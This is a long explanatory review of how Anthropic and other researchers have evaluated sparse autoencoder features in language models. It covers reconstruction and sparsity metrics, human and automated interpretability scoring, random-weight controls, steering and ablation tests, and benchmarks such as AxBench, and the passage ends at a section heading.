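# How Anthropic has evaluated sparse autoencoder features, from Towards Monosemanticity to attribution graphs

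## Towards Monosemanticity (2023): the first features and the first tests

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. Training pushes an SAE to rebuild the activity accurately using only a few pieces at a time, but it doesn't push the pieces to be understandable, so researchers have to check that separately. Anthropic published its first full study of the method, Towards Monosemanticity, in October 2023.

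A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A neuron supplies one number in such a list. Many neurons are hard to interpret individually because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are absent from most text, so only a few combinations interfere with each other at once. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, started from the same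 hypothesis and developed the same method in parallel.

A feature is one such combination as an SAE finds it: a direction in the model's activation space, with a number for how active it is on each token. The SAE has two layers. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into feature activations f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be fully off. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

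x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to minimise, on average,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the L1 penalty, which increases with total feature activation, and λ sets its weight. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length of one because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

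Researchers usually describe a trained SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's real activations:

loss recovered = (loss with layer zeroed − loss with SAE) / (loss with layer zeroed − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00, which rises to 4.00 with the layer zeroed and to 3.21 with the SAE in place. Loss recovered is then (4.00 − 3.21) / (4.00 − 3.00), or 79%.

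### The search for a measure

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that still has the problem. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their analysis concerns a run with 4,096 features, called A/1. They set aside 168 of these features that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 more that fired on fewer than one in a million. The team could interpret almost none of the very rare features and took them for an artefact of SAE training. The ratings below therefore cover only the remaining features, about nine tenths of the dictionary.

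In most machine learning, a researcher can tell whether a method is working from a single number, such as the error on held-out data. Towards Monosemanticity looked for a similar number for sparse autoencoders and tried a measure from information theory, which treats the best dictionary as the one that minimises the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. The measure did not generally match the researchers' own sense of which features were interpretable, or even how sparse the features were. A run with hundreds of features active per token and a low reconstruction error could score better than a much sparser run.

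So they fell back on four signals:

- inspection by eye, to see whether the features seemed interpretable
- feature density, meaning how many features were alive and on what share of tokens they fired
- the reconstruction error
- toy models, where the researchers knew the true features and could check whether the SAE found them

Inspecting features by eye was the only direct way to judge whether a feature in a real language model meant anything, and it was unreliable because some features looked like nonsense until someone studied them for longer. Towards Monosemanticity says that better metrics would be very helpful, and the rest of the paper is largely an attempt to work without them.

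### One feature, tested closely

Towards Monosemanticity gives its most detailed evidence for a handful of features, which the authors say they cherry-picked because a computer can easily recognise the text they respond to. One responds to Arabic script. To test it, the authors built a proxy, a formula that estimates how much more likely a string is in Arabic-script text than in the dataset as a whole. This let them compare the feature with the proxy over millions of tokens.

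Towards Monosemanticity first tested its Arabic script feature for specificity, because a feature that fires only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% at activations above 5. Weak activations are less worrying because they affect the model's output less, but this does not explain why the feature fires weakly on other text.

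The Arabic feature's sensitivity was lower. It missed several instances of the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature fired on exactly those instances. The dictionary represented the concept with several features. Where the tokeniser splits a character into two tokens, this feature typically fires only on the last. Across 40 million tokens, its activity correlated with the proxy at 0.74.

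The causal tests carry more weight because an SAE trains only on activations, not on their effects on the model's output. Any match between a feature's effects and the text that activates it therefore did not come from the training procedure. Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature, setting it to zero throughout a passage, and the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while pinning the feature at its highest observed value, and the model generated text that fitted their interpretation. Pinning is an early form of what researchers now call steering, which Anthropic tried on a much larger model the next year.

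Towards Monosemanticity tested whether the SAE had merely picked out a neuron that already responded specifically to Arabic. It had not, since the neuron most correlated with the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small part of its activity. The authors also trained a second transformer from a different random start, trained a separate SAE on it, and found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

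That last result is better than typical. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Matching looks even more fragile in later work by the research group EleutherAI, which trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only their random initialisation, and found that about 53% of features were shared. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, and larger SAEs overlapped less. A match in a second model is therefore decent evidence that the Arabic feature is not an accident, but a feature without a match could still be meaningful.

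The proxy can also mislead. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, the correlation was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attributed most of this to the proxy, which also picks up hexadecimal strings, and the SAE has a separate feature for those. The proxy for a DNA feature had the opposite problem. It missed sequences that contained spaces or punctuation, and in all but two of the sampled disagreements the text was DNA. These explanations are convincing for the examples given, but when the correlation was low, the authors had to go back to reading examples and judging for themselves, which the proxy was supposed to replace. For most features, such as the paper's example of text about fantasy games, nobody can write a simple proxy.

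### Rating the typical feature

For the rest of the dictionary the authors turned to ratings. "At present, we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment," they wrote, and the human in question was one of them, Adam Jermyn, who scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He had also helped to write the rubric. It awards up to 3 points for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 3 for how well the output effects fit it, and 3 for how specific it is, which makes 14. (A further point is available only when some output effects do not fit.)

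Jermyn looked at examples from across each unit's range of activations, not only those on which it fired hardest. Towards Monosemanticity divided the range, from zero to the unit's maximum, into 11 equal intervals, sampled evenly from them, and had each interval scored against the interpretation of the unit as a whole. The team thought its earlier work had relied too heavily on the strongest examples, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at the top of their range and show their other meanings only lower down.

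The scoring was slow. Jermyn scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval got 12 out of 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant he could not form even a hypothesis about it. One rater's taste is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although it could explain the absolute level of the scores. Towards Monosemanticity calls its threshold for "quite interpretable", a score above 8, very subjective. Stronger activation intervals fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones. One reason the paper suggests is that a learned feature may point in a slightly different direction from the one the researchers wanted to find.

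To cover more features, *Towards Monosemanticity* used automated interpretability, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published a few months earlier. Claude was given 49 examples of text with a feature's activations marked and wrote a short explanation of the feature. In a fresh conversation, Claude used only that explanation and some worked demonstrations on other features to predict the activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The feature's score was the Spearman correlation between the 540 predicted activations and the real ones, which compares their rank order. Twenty of the 60 examples contained the tokens that most strongly activated the feature, but in other contexts, so an explanation like "fires on *the*" would fail for a feature that fires on *the* only in writing about machine learning. Features scored clearly higher than neurons.

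How far to trust that score depends on the choice of examples. Most features are inactive on nearly all text, so Towards Monosemanticity oversampled examples where they activate. When it reweighted the examples to match real text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. The paper's defence is reasonable, because when almost all the weight is on inactive tokens, an explanation can score well by predicting zero everywhere, and a few false positives are enough to give an explanation a low score. Still, the comparison between features and neurons depends on how the examples are sampled, and there is no single correct way to sample them.

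Claude was also given an explanation of a feature or neuron and asked whether that feature or neuron made a particular output token more likely. Half the tokens were drawn at random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons.

Automated scoring has since become far cheaper. EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, at $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. But as EleutherAI researchers point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a low score can still mean either that the feature is muddled or that the explanation was bad, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

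### How much of the layer the features capture

Individual features can be rated as interpretable even when the dictionary misses most of what the layer does, so Towards Monosemanticity used loss recovered to measure how much the dictionary captures. A/1 recovered 79%, and the paper's largest dictionary, with 131,072 features for 512 neurons, recovered 94.5%.

The researchers asked readers to take both figures "with a significant grain of salt". One reason is that they expected each further gain to require more features than the last, so the missing 21% may correspond to far more than a fifth of all the features. They also doubted that every feature counted in the 79% was cleanly interpretable. The formula doesn't measure interpretability, so an autoencoder with no sparsity and no meaningful features could score 100%.

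Another problem is the baseline. Zeroing a layer does unusual damage to the model, and the more it raises the loss, the higher any SAE scores. In the example above, if zeroing the layer had raised the loss to 10.00 instead of 4.00, the same SAE, with its loss of 3.21, would score 97%. Bricken and colleagues say in their appendix that the zeroed layer may be an especially bad baseline and that they consider the percentage an overestimate. In informal experiments, they also reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small layer in place of the full one. I find this the most damaging caveat because it means that a much cruder layer can also recover most of the loss.

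Later work gave more direct reason to doubt reconstruction as a test of SAE features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four current kinds of SAE on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all from the most frequent, and the best found 43%. Artificial data is simpler than a language model's activations, so the percentages may not carry over, but the features these SAEs missed were mostly the rare ones, which were already a concern in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

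### The control with shuffled weights

An SAE could also find interpretable features that reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. For example, Arabic letters cluster together in any corpus, and some of that pattern will survive in the activations of a network that has learned nothing. To test for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, which keeps the individual weights but destroys their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the result.

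Many of the scrambled model's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary bits of LaTeX or code, and the authors could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. The human ratings supported this conclusion, but partly because the rubric gives points for sensible effects on the output, which a scrambled model's features cannot have.

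The automated activation scores gave a different result, with the scrambled model's features having a higher median score than the real model's in the appendix. Single-token features caused this, because "fires on *span*" is a complete explanation and Claude can predict activations from it almost perfectly. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher, and the scrambled model's scored about the same as ordinary neurons.

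In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined the question in larger models. They compared trained and random-weight versions of the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For their main score, called fuzzing, they marked tokens in a text, gave a language model an explanation of the feature, and asked it whether the marks fell where the feature fires. In many settings the trained and random models scored similarly, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. A control in which every token received fresh random noise as its input scored near chance, so fuzzing can produce low scores.

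Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as finding that automated scores separate random from trained one-layer models. The output test did, with the scrambled model scoring 50%, but the activation test found the opposite. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they show a difference by measuring how widely a feature's activity spreads over distinct tokens. This spread grows in later layers of trained models but stays low in random models, as one would expect if most features in random models track one token or a few.

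Replies in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly accepted the numbers but disputed their importance. One commenter blamed the evaluation method and was ready to bet that features from random networks are "qualitatively much worse". Another pointed to the 2023 control and argued that the scores are similar because of single-token features, which are the easiest kind to describe. This explanation fits the token-spread result well and leaves less disagreement than the paper's title suggests. It defends the features but makes the score less useful, because if the easiest features to explain are the least informative about the model, a high average is weak evidence of what an SAE has found.

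Korznikov and colleagues later randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited way from a random start, and trained the rest as usual. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Every version still learned something, which makes the comparison less stark. For example, a decoder direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, which leaves considerable room for training.

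## Scaling Monosemanticity (2024): tests on a production model

Anthropic's 2023 results came from a one-layer transformer, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They used activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and took them from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features.

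The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all of them, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead features, which never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, made up about 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working features.

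The main reconstruction figure is now variance explained, where in 2023 it was loss recovered. It compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the activations)

Variance explained doesn't depend on how the model uses its activations. Suppose a direction with 2% of the variance determines whether the next word is "he" or "she". An SAE that missed only that direction would explain 98% of the variance, but a model running on its reconstruction would lose the distinction. Loss recovered would reflect that damage, though unlike variance explained, it depends on the zeroed-layer baseline. Comparing the 65% with the 79% from 2023 therefore doesn't show which SAEs were better, and neither metric measures interpretability. The "at least 65%" figure covers all three SAEs, so it also doesn't show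 how much the extra features helped.

### Choosing a size by training loss

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, adding features means training for fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss to choose between the two. They trained SAEs across a range of sizes and durations and found that as compute increased, the lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used this analysis to set the number of training steps for the 34-million-feature SAE.

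Scaling Monosemanticity gave an empirical reason for judging dictionaries by their loss. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, and they also tended to do better on L0 and on the number of dead features. The team called the loss "a useful proxy" if λ, the L1 coefficient, was reasonable, but had "little confidence that it is optimal". The condition matters because the coefficient sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The team fixed it at 5, and comparing losses at that value can't show whether another value would have given more interpretable features. A lower loss also didn't always mean fewer dead features, since the larger SAEs reached lower losses but had far more of them.

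### Scoring abstract features

The kind of proxy that the team had used for its Arabic feature does not exist for discussions of neuroscience or mistakes in code. Templeton and colleagues instead gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, a description of a feature and text on which the feature fired, and had it score the match:

- 0 if the feature was irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1 if it was related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the marked text
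- 2 if it was loosely related to the marked text, or related to the text nearby
- 3 if it cleanly identified the marked text

Opus scored roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the researchers checked some of the scores by hand. They had chosen features with straightforward interpretations and did not present them as typical.

This test measures specificity, using a model's judgement instead of a formula. It also favours broad descriptions. "Famous landmarks" fits more text than "the Golden Gate Bridge", so a feature can score highly under a description that is broader than what it responds to. Sensitivity tests can catch this by starting with text that fits the description and checking whether the feature fires. Scaling Monosemanticity reports that sensitivity was harder to measure, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias.

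### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the four features, from the largest SAE, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, which get lower Opus scores. Scaling Monosemanticity suggests that weak activation might represent low confidence or a related idea, that the SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or that the description might be slightly wrong. The specificity scores don't distinguish between these explanations, which have quite different implications for whether the feature is clean.

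As a basic check on sensitivity, the team ran the model on the first sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every example. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Both results are hard to explain if the feature only tracks a string of letters.

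The team then steered the model by clamping the feature to 10 times its highest observed value, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. To do this, they split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. If the feature's activation is f, its direction is d and the clamped value is c, everything else cancels and the new vector is

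x + (c − f)d

So the demonstration tests a single direction. The result would be the same even if the rest of the dictionary were useless or the SAE explained only 10% of the variance.

The model also represents the bridge with other features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active features include one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of particular bridges and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

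### The code error feature

To test a more abstract concept, the team chose programming, where correctness can be defined exactly. A feature in the smallest SAE fired on a Python function with the variable "right" mistyped as "rihgt". The team then wrote examples to rule out simpler interpretations. The feature fired on the same bug in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python, but it did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, which don't involve typos. In the dataset, it was also active on array overflows, false assertions and programs that exit with an error code.

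These tests are better evidence than a page of strongly activating examples because each could have shown that the interpretation was wrong. They don't establish that the feature covers every error in code, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that many other features represent errors too.

Steering worked in both directions. When the researchers clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum on a prompt with correct code, Sonnet produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. If they also added another Python prompt marker at the end, Sonnet rewrote the function correctly. They described this result as "somewhat delicate" because it depended on details of the prompt.

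### Random features against neurons

The case studies show that some features are interpretable. To test features more broadly, Templeton and colleagues used Opus to repeat the 2023 automated test on 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons. The features scored significantly higher on average than the neurons and were more specific on the 0 to 3 scale. The researchers also inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and found the features clearer.

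The team also tested whether the SAE's features merely duplicated individual neurons. They took a random subset of features from the smallest SAE and calculated each feature's correlation with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

Random sampling avoids the problem of hand-picked examples. But neurons are a weak baseline, and the doubts Heap and colleagues later raised about automated scores apply here too. The comparison therefore supports the claim that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, but it is weaker evidence that the features reflect what Sonnet has learned.

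### What the dictionary leaves out

The coverage test starts from a concept and checks whether the dictionary has a feature for it, whereas the tests above all start from a feature. The researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Sonnet explain each one. A person then judged whether any explanation specifically described that concept.

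Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and many streets within them, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To find out why, the team looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones often did not. A concept had an even chance of having a feature if it occurred slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the SAE's number of working features (12 million for the largest SAE). By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working features to have an even chance.

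A missing feature doesn't mean the information is missing. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Still, someone using such a dictionary to check whether a model is representing a rare and dangerous idea could find no feature for it even when the model is representing it. Scaling Monosemanticity says the team was probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with the methods available then would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

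### What steering proves

Templeton and colleagues called the steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations matched how the model uses its features. The results do show that the features causally influence the model's output. The team chose each interpretation from text that activates the feature, then intervened on text where the feature was inactive, and the output changed to match the interpretation. They got similar results with features for scam emails, insecure code and sycophantic praise. When they set the praise feature to 5 times its maximum, Sonnet told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius.

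But the researchers chose these cases, and most required setting the feature to values it never reaches by itself. A direction that mixes two concepts could also pass this test if one of them dominates the output under strong enough steering. The comparison with a simpler method also used selected cases. The team took seven features already known to steer well and tried to match each with a vector computed from one or two examples of the concept. The simple vectors worked in two cases and failed in five. This selection favored the features, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better in general. The researchers also noted that simple vectors might do as well or better with more examples.

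Ablation is a gentler test because it only removes activity that is already present. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet answers "Sacramento". The five features whose removal hurt that answer most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which match the steps a person would expect. Scaling Monosemanticity describes the example as somewhat cherry-picked. A feature's activity was a poor predictor of its influence. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and across this example and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12.

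Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured the effects of steering instead of demonstrating them with examples. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and politics, varied the steering factor from −20 to 20, and ran the steered model on multiple-choice tests. Two tests measured general and medical knowledge, and the others measured social bias and opinions on abortion and immigration. Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. If the factors are in the same units as the earlier multiples, as the shared method suggests, the Golden Gate demonstration, at 10, was outside the range in which the model still works properly.

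Within the range, some effects matched the features' labels and others didn't. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. The anti-abortion feature also shifted answers on immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs shifted them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature fires don't reliably predict what steering it will do. A feature for presenting multiple perspectives reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test.

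Off-target effects could mean that a feature represents more than one concept, but they could also come from the model itself. In the study's appendix, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used ordinary prompts instead of steering to tell Sonnet to hold various views on abortion, and its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. If opinions on the two subjects are linked inside the model, even a feature that represents only one of them would affect the other. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, and they cover only 29 features out of millions, with ten sampled answers per question.

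### AxBench and the replies

Neither Anthropic study compared steering with other methods on a large scale. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, did so for 500 concepts on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, using SAEs that Google had released. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

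| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation on text without a concept from the average on text with it. The method is similar to the simple vectors that mostly failed in Anthropic's seven cases, but with more than a hundred examples per concept, it beat SAEs at both tasks.

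The last two rows matter most for interpretability. Choosing the feature with labelled examples nearly closed the gap in detection, which means that many of the SAEs contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the automatic label had pointed to the wrong one. *AxBench* attributes part of the poor result to labels that favour individual tokens over abstract ideas. The features chosen with labelled examples were better at detection but no better at steering, which fits Anthropic's finding that a feature's effect on the model can differ from what its activating inputs suggest.

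Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) based their reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, on that difference. They scored features separately for matching the input and for promoting related words in the output, and found that few features do both. Steering hard with a feature that fires on "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase. Steering with another feature, which had a high output score, produced fluent sentences about hair. Keeping only features with high output scores raised the benchmark result at one layer to 0.546, compared with 0.191 in the original study and 0.602 for LoRA. Selection explains only part of that gain, because their unfiltered features already scored 0.293. Both of their scores also depend on the words that a feature's direction promotes most directly. Features in the middle layers, where Anthropic found its abstract features, scored low on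 both, so the scores may miss effects that depend on processing in later layers.

Other researchers also got better results by selecting features. Xu Wang and colleagues, in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), raised the average score on the smaller Gemma model from 0.133 to 0.328. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching their activity to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several sites, the results were about as good as LoRA's but still below prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection made little difference. This suggests that a feature with a well-tested label often has the expected effect, a more hopeful conclusion than Arad and colleagues reached.

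The replies show that SAEs contain features that steer well, but they found these features by discarding most of the others. This selection helps someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't make the typical feature any cleaner. Steering less well than a prompt also doesn't count against a feature as an explanation, since developers train models to follow prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research, as a way to check that a feature's label is right.

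### "Inability to Evaluate"

Templeton and colleagues listed "Inability to Evaluate" among their work's limitations. As in 2023, they had no principled objective to optimise, so they used reconstruction and sparsity as proxies. They did not know how to trade one against the other, or how to tell whether a trade-off was good. They could therefore study in detail how to lower the training loss without knowing whether a lower loss brought them closer to what they wanted.

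The problem was still open two years later. The abstract of the May 2026 version of "Scaling Monosemanticity" repeats the main findings, including the steering results, then states that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

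## Circuits Updates in 2024: testing the measures themselves

While Templeton and colleagues relied on reconstruction and sparsity as proxies, others on the same team were testing how far to trust them. They published their findings in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal notes that they ask readers to treat like "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. Several notes report results that were unfavorable to the team's own methods.

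### The tanh penalty

The L1 penalty makes SAEs underestimate feature activations, an effect called shrinkage. If a feature's true activation is a and the SAE gives it the value f, training minimises (a − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, so the SAE's value is λ/2 too low however strongly the feature fires. The team thought this was partly why its SAEs recovered less of the loss than it had hoped.

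In February 2024 Adam Jermyn and colleagues reported trying a different penalty:

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then flattens out. A tanh penalty therefore pushes a weakly active feature towards zero as hard as L1 would, but barely shrinks a strongly active one.

SAEs trained with the tanh penalty did clearly better on the usual measures, recovering more of the loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues traced the problem to features that fired too often, with the most frequent firing on more than 10% of tokens. Varying A and B over a wide range didn't help, nor did small changes to the SAE's design.

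L0 doesn't reveal this kind of problem because it only adds up how often all the features fire. Ten features that fire on every token contribute 10 to L0, and so do 10,000 features that each fire on one token in a thousand. Only the rarer features could each pick out something specific.

Anthropic's August update reports that the problem had gone. SAEs trained with tanh now had about as many high-frequency features as other recent designs, and those features were roughly as interpretable. The team's best guess was that general changes to its training setup had fixed the problem, but it had not run experiments to find out which change did it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) includes a tanh penalty in the team's recommended setup. L0 and loss recovered had not revealed the problem in February.

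### Choosing the sparsity coefficient

Anthropic's April update includes results for small models at three values of λ, the L1 coefficient. These are the figures for a one-layer model with a dictionary of 131,072 features:

| λ | L0 | Normalised MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

Raising λ from 2 to 10 cuts the number of active features per token from 100 to 20, but it raises the share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover from 1.7% to 8.6%. A researcher who has to read through every active feature on a token would prefer the higher setting, while one who wants to account for as much of the model's behaviour as possible would prefer the lower. Going from 2 to 5 removes 61 active features and reduces loss recovered by 1.9 points, whereas going from 5 to 10 removes only 19 more and reduces it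 by another 5 points. That might be a reason to stop at 5, the team's default, though the table doesn't measure whether the features mean anything.

The training loss can't be used to choose the coefficient λ either. Changing λ changes the formula for the loss, so losses at different values of λ can't be compared. The team therefore relied on the judgment of the people inspecting the features, and chose the value that gave "the most useful features for downstream interpretability analyses".

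L0 was also less stable than it appears in the table. In one case the team trained an SAE with half as many features for twice as long. MSE and the L1 term changed by less than 1%, but L0 fell by 30%. This is probably because L0 counts a feature firing at 0.01 the same as one firing at 10, so an SAE can lose many very weak activations with little effect on MSE or the L1 term. On a plot of L0 against MSE, the smaller SAE would look like a large improvement.

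With λ fixed, the team relied heavily on the loss to judge changes to the training setup. It was generally keen to adopt a change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the setup at about the same loss. The team acknowledged that this work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about". In a companion note on scaling laws, which studied a four-layer transformer, Jack Lindsey and colleagues warned that the relationship between the loss and the usefulness of features is imperfect and "may break down at sufficient scale". A month later, Templeton and colleagues published SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, sized in the same way.

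### Whether the model uses the features

A feature can be easy to interpret and help with reconstruction without being something the model computes with. In the April update Lindsey tested this on the same kind of small model, with an SAE trained on the residual stream after the third of four layers. For each feature, Lindsey took a sample of text on which it was active and either removed its contribution or doubled it. If the feature has activation f and direction d, the activation vector x becomes

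x − fd (ablation) or x + fd (doubling)

The two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction. Lindsey then measured how much each raised the model's loss.

Almost any change to the activations does some damage, so the result depends on what it is compared with. The first control moved the activations by the same distance in a random direction. Lindsey considered this arguably too weak, because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. An SAE trained to reconstruct them tends to place its features in the directions that vary most, while a random direction mostly points somewhere less important. Lindsey therefore added a stronger control, along with several more structured perturbations of the same size.

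Lindsey concluded that models "listen" to feature values significantly more than chance would predict, but called the results preliminary. Ablating features also did much more damage than doubling them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, offered a reason that has little to do with features. They found that perturbations change the output more when they subtract part of the original activation, which ablation does by definition.

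They also built a tougher control for GPT-2, replacing the purely random direction with the difference between two random vectors drawn to have the same statistics as real activations. Every group of SAE features they tested still changed the output more than purely random directions did. Some groups changed it more than the new control did and others less, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Features from sparser SAEs had larger effects.

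A later LessWrong post with preliminary results, *Finding features in transformers*, is less favourable to SAEs. It covers three larger open models and uses differences between real activations as the random control. Moving activations along an SAE feature's direction usually had about the same effect as moving them along a random one, even for the features most active on the text. Directions computed from matched pairs of prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin, changed the model's later activations with much smaller perturbations. These experiments perturbed early layers and used only a few contrasting concepts, so they don't rule out stronger effects for features elsewhere.

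Together, the follow-ups weaken Lindsey's conclusion but don't overturn it. SAE features do matter more than arbitrary directions, but much of that advantage may come from lying along directions where activations vary most. If so, any method that finds high-variance directions would share it. Features also differ in ways the average doesn't show. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

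### How often features miss their concept

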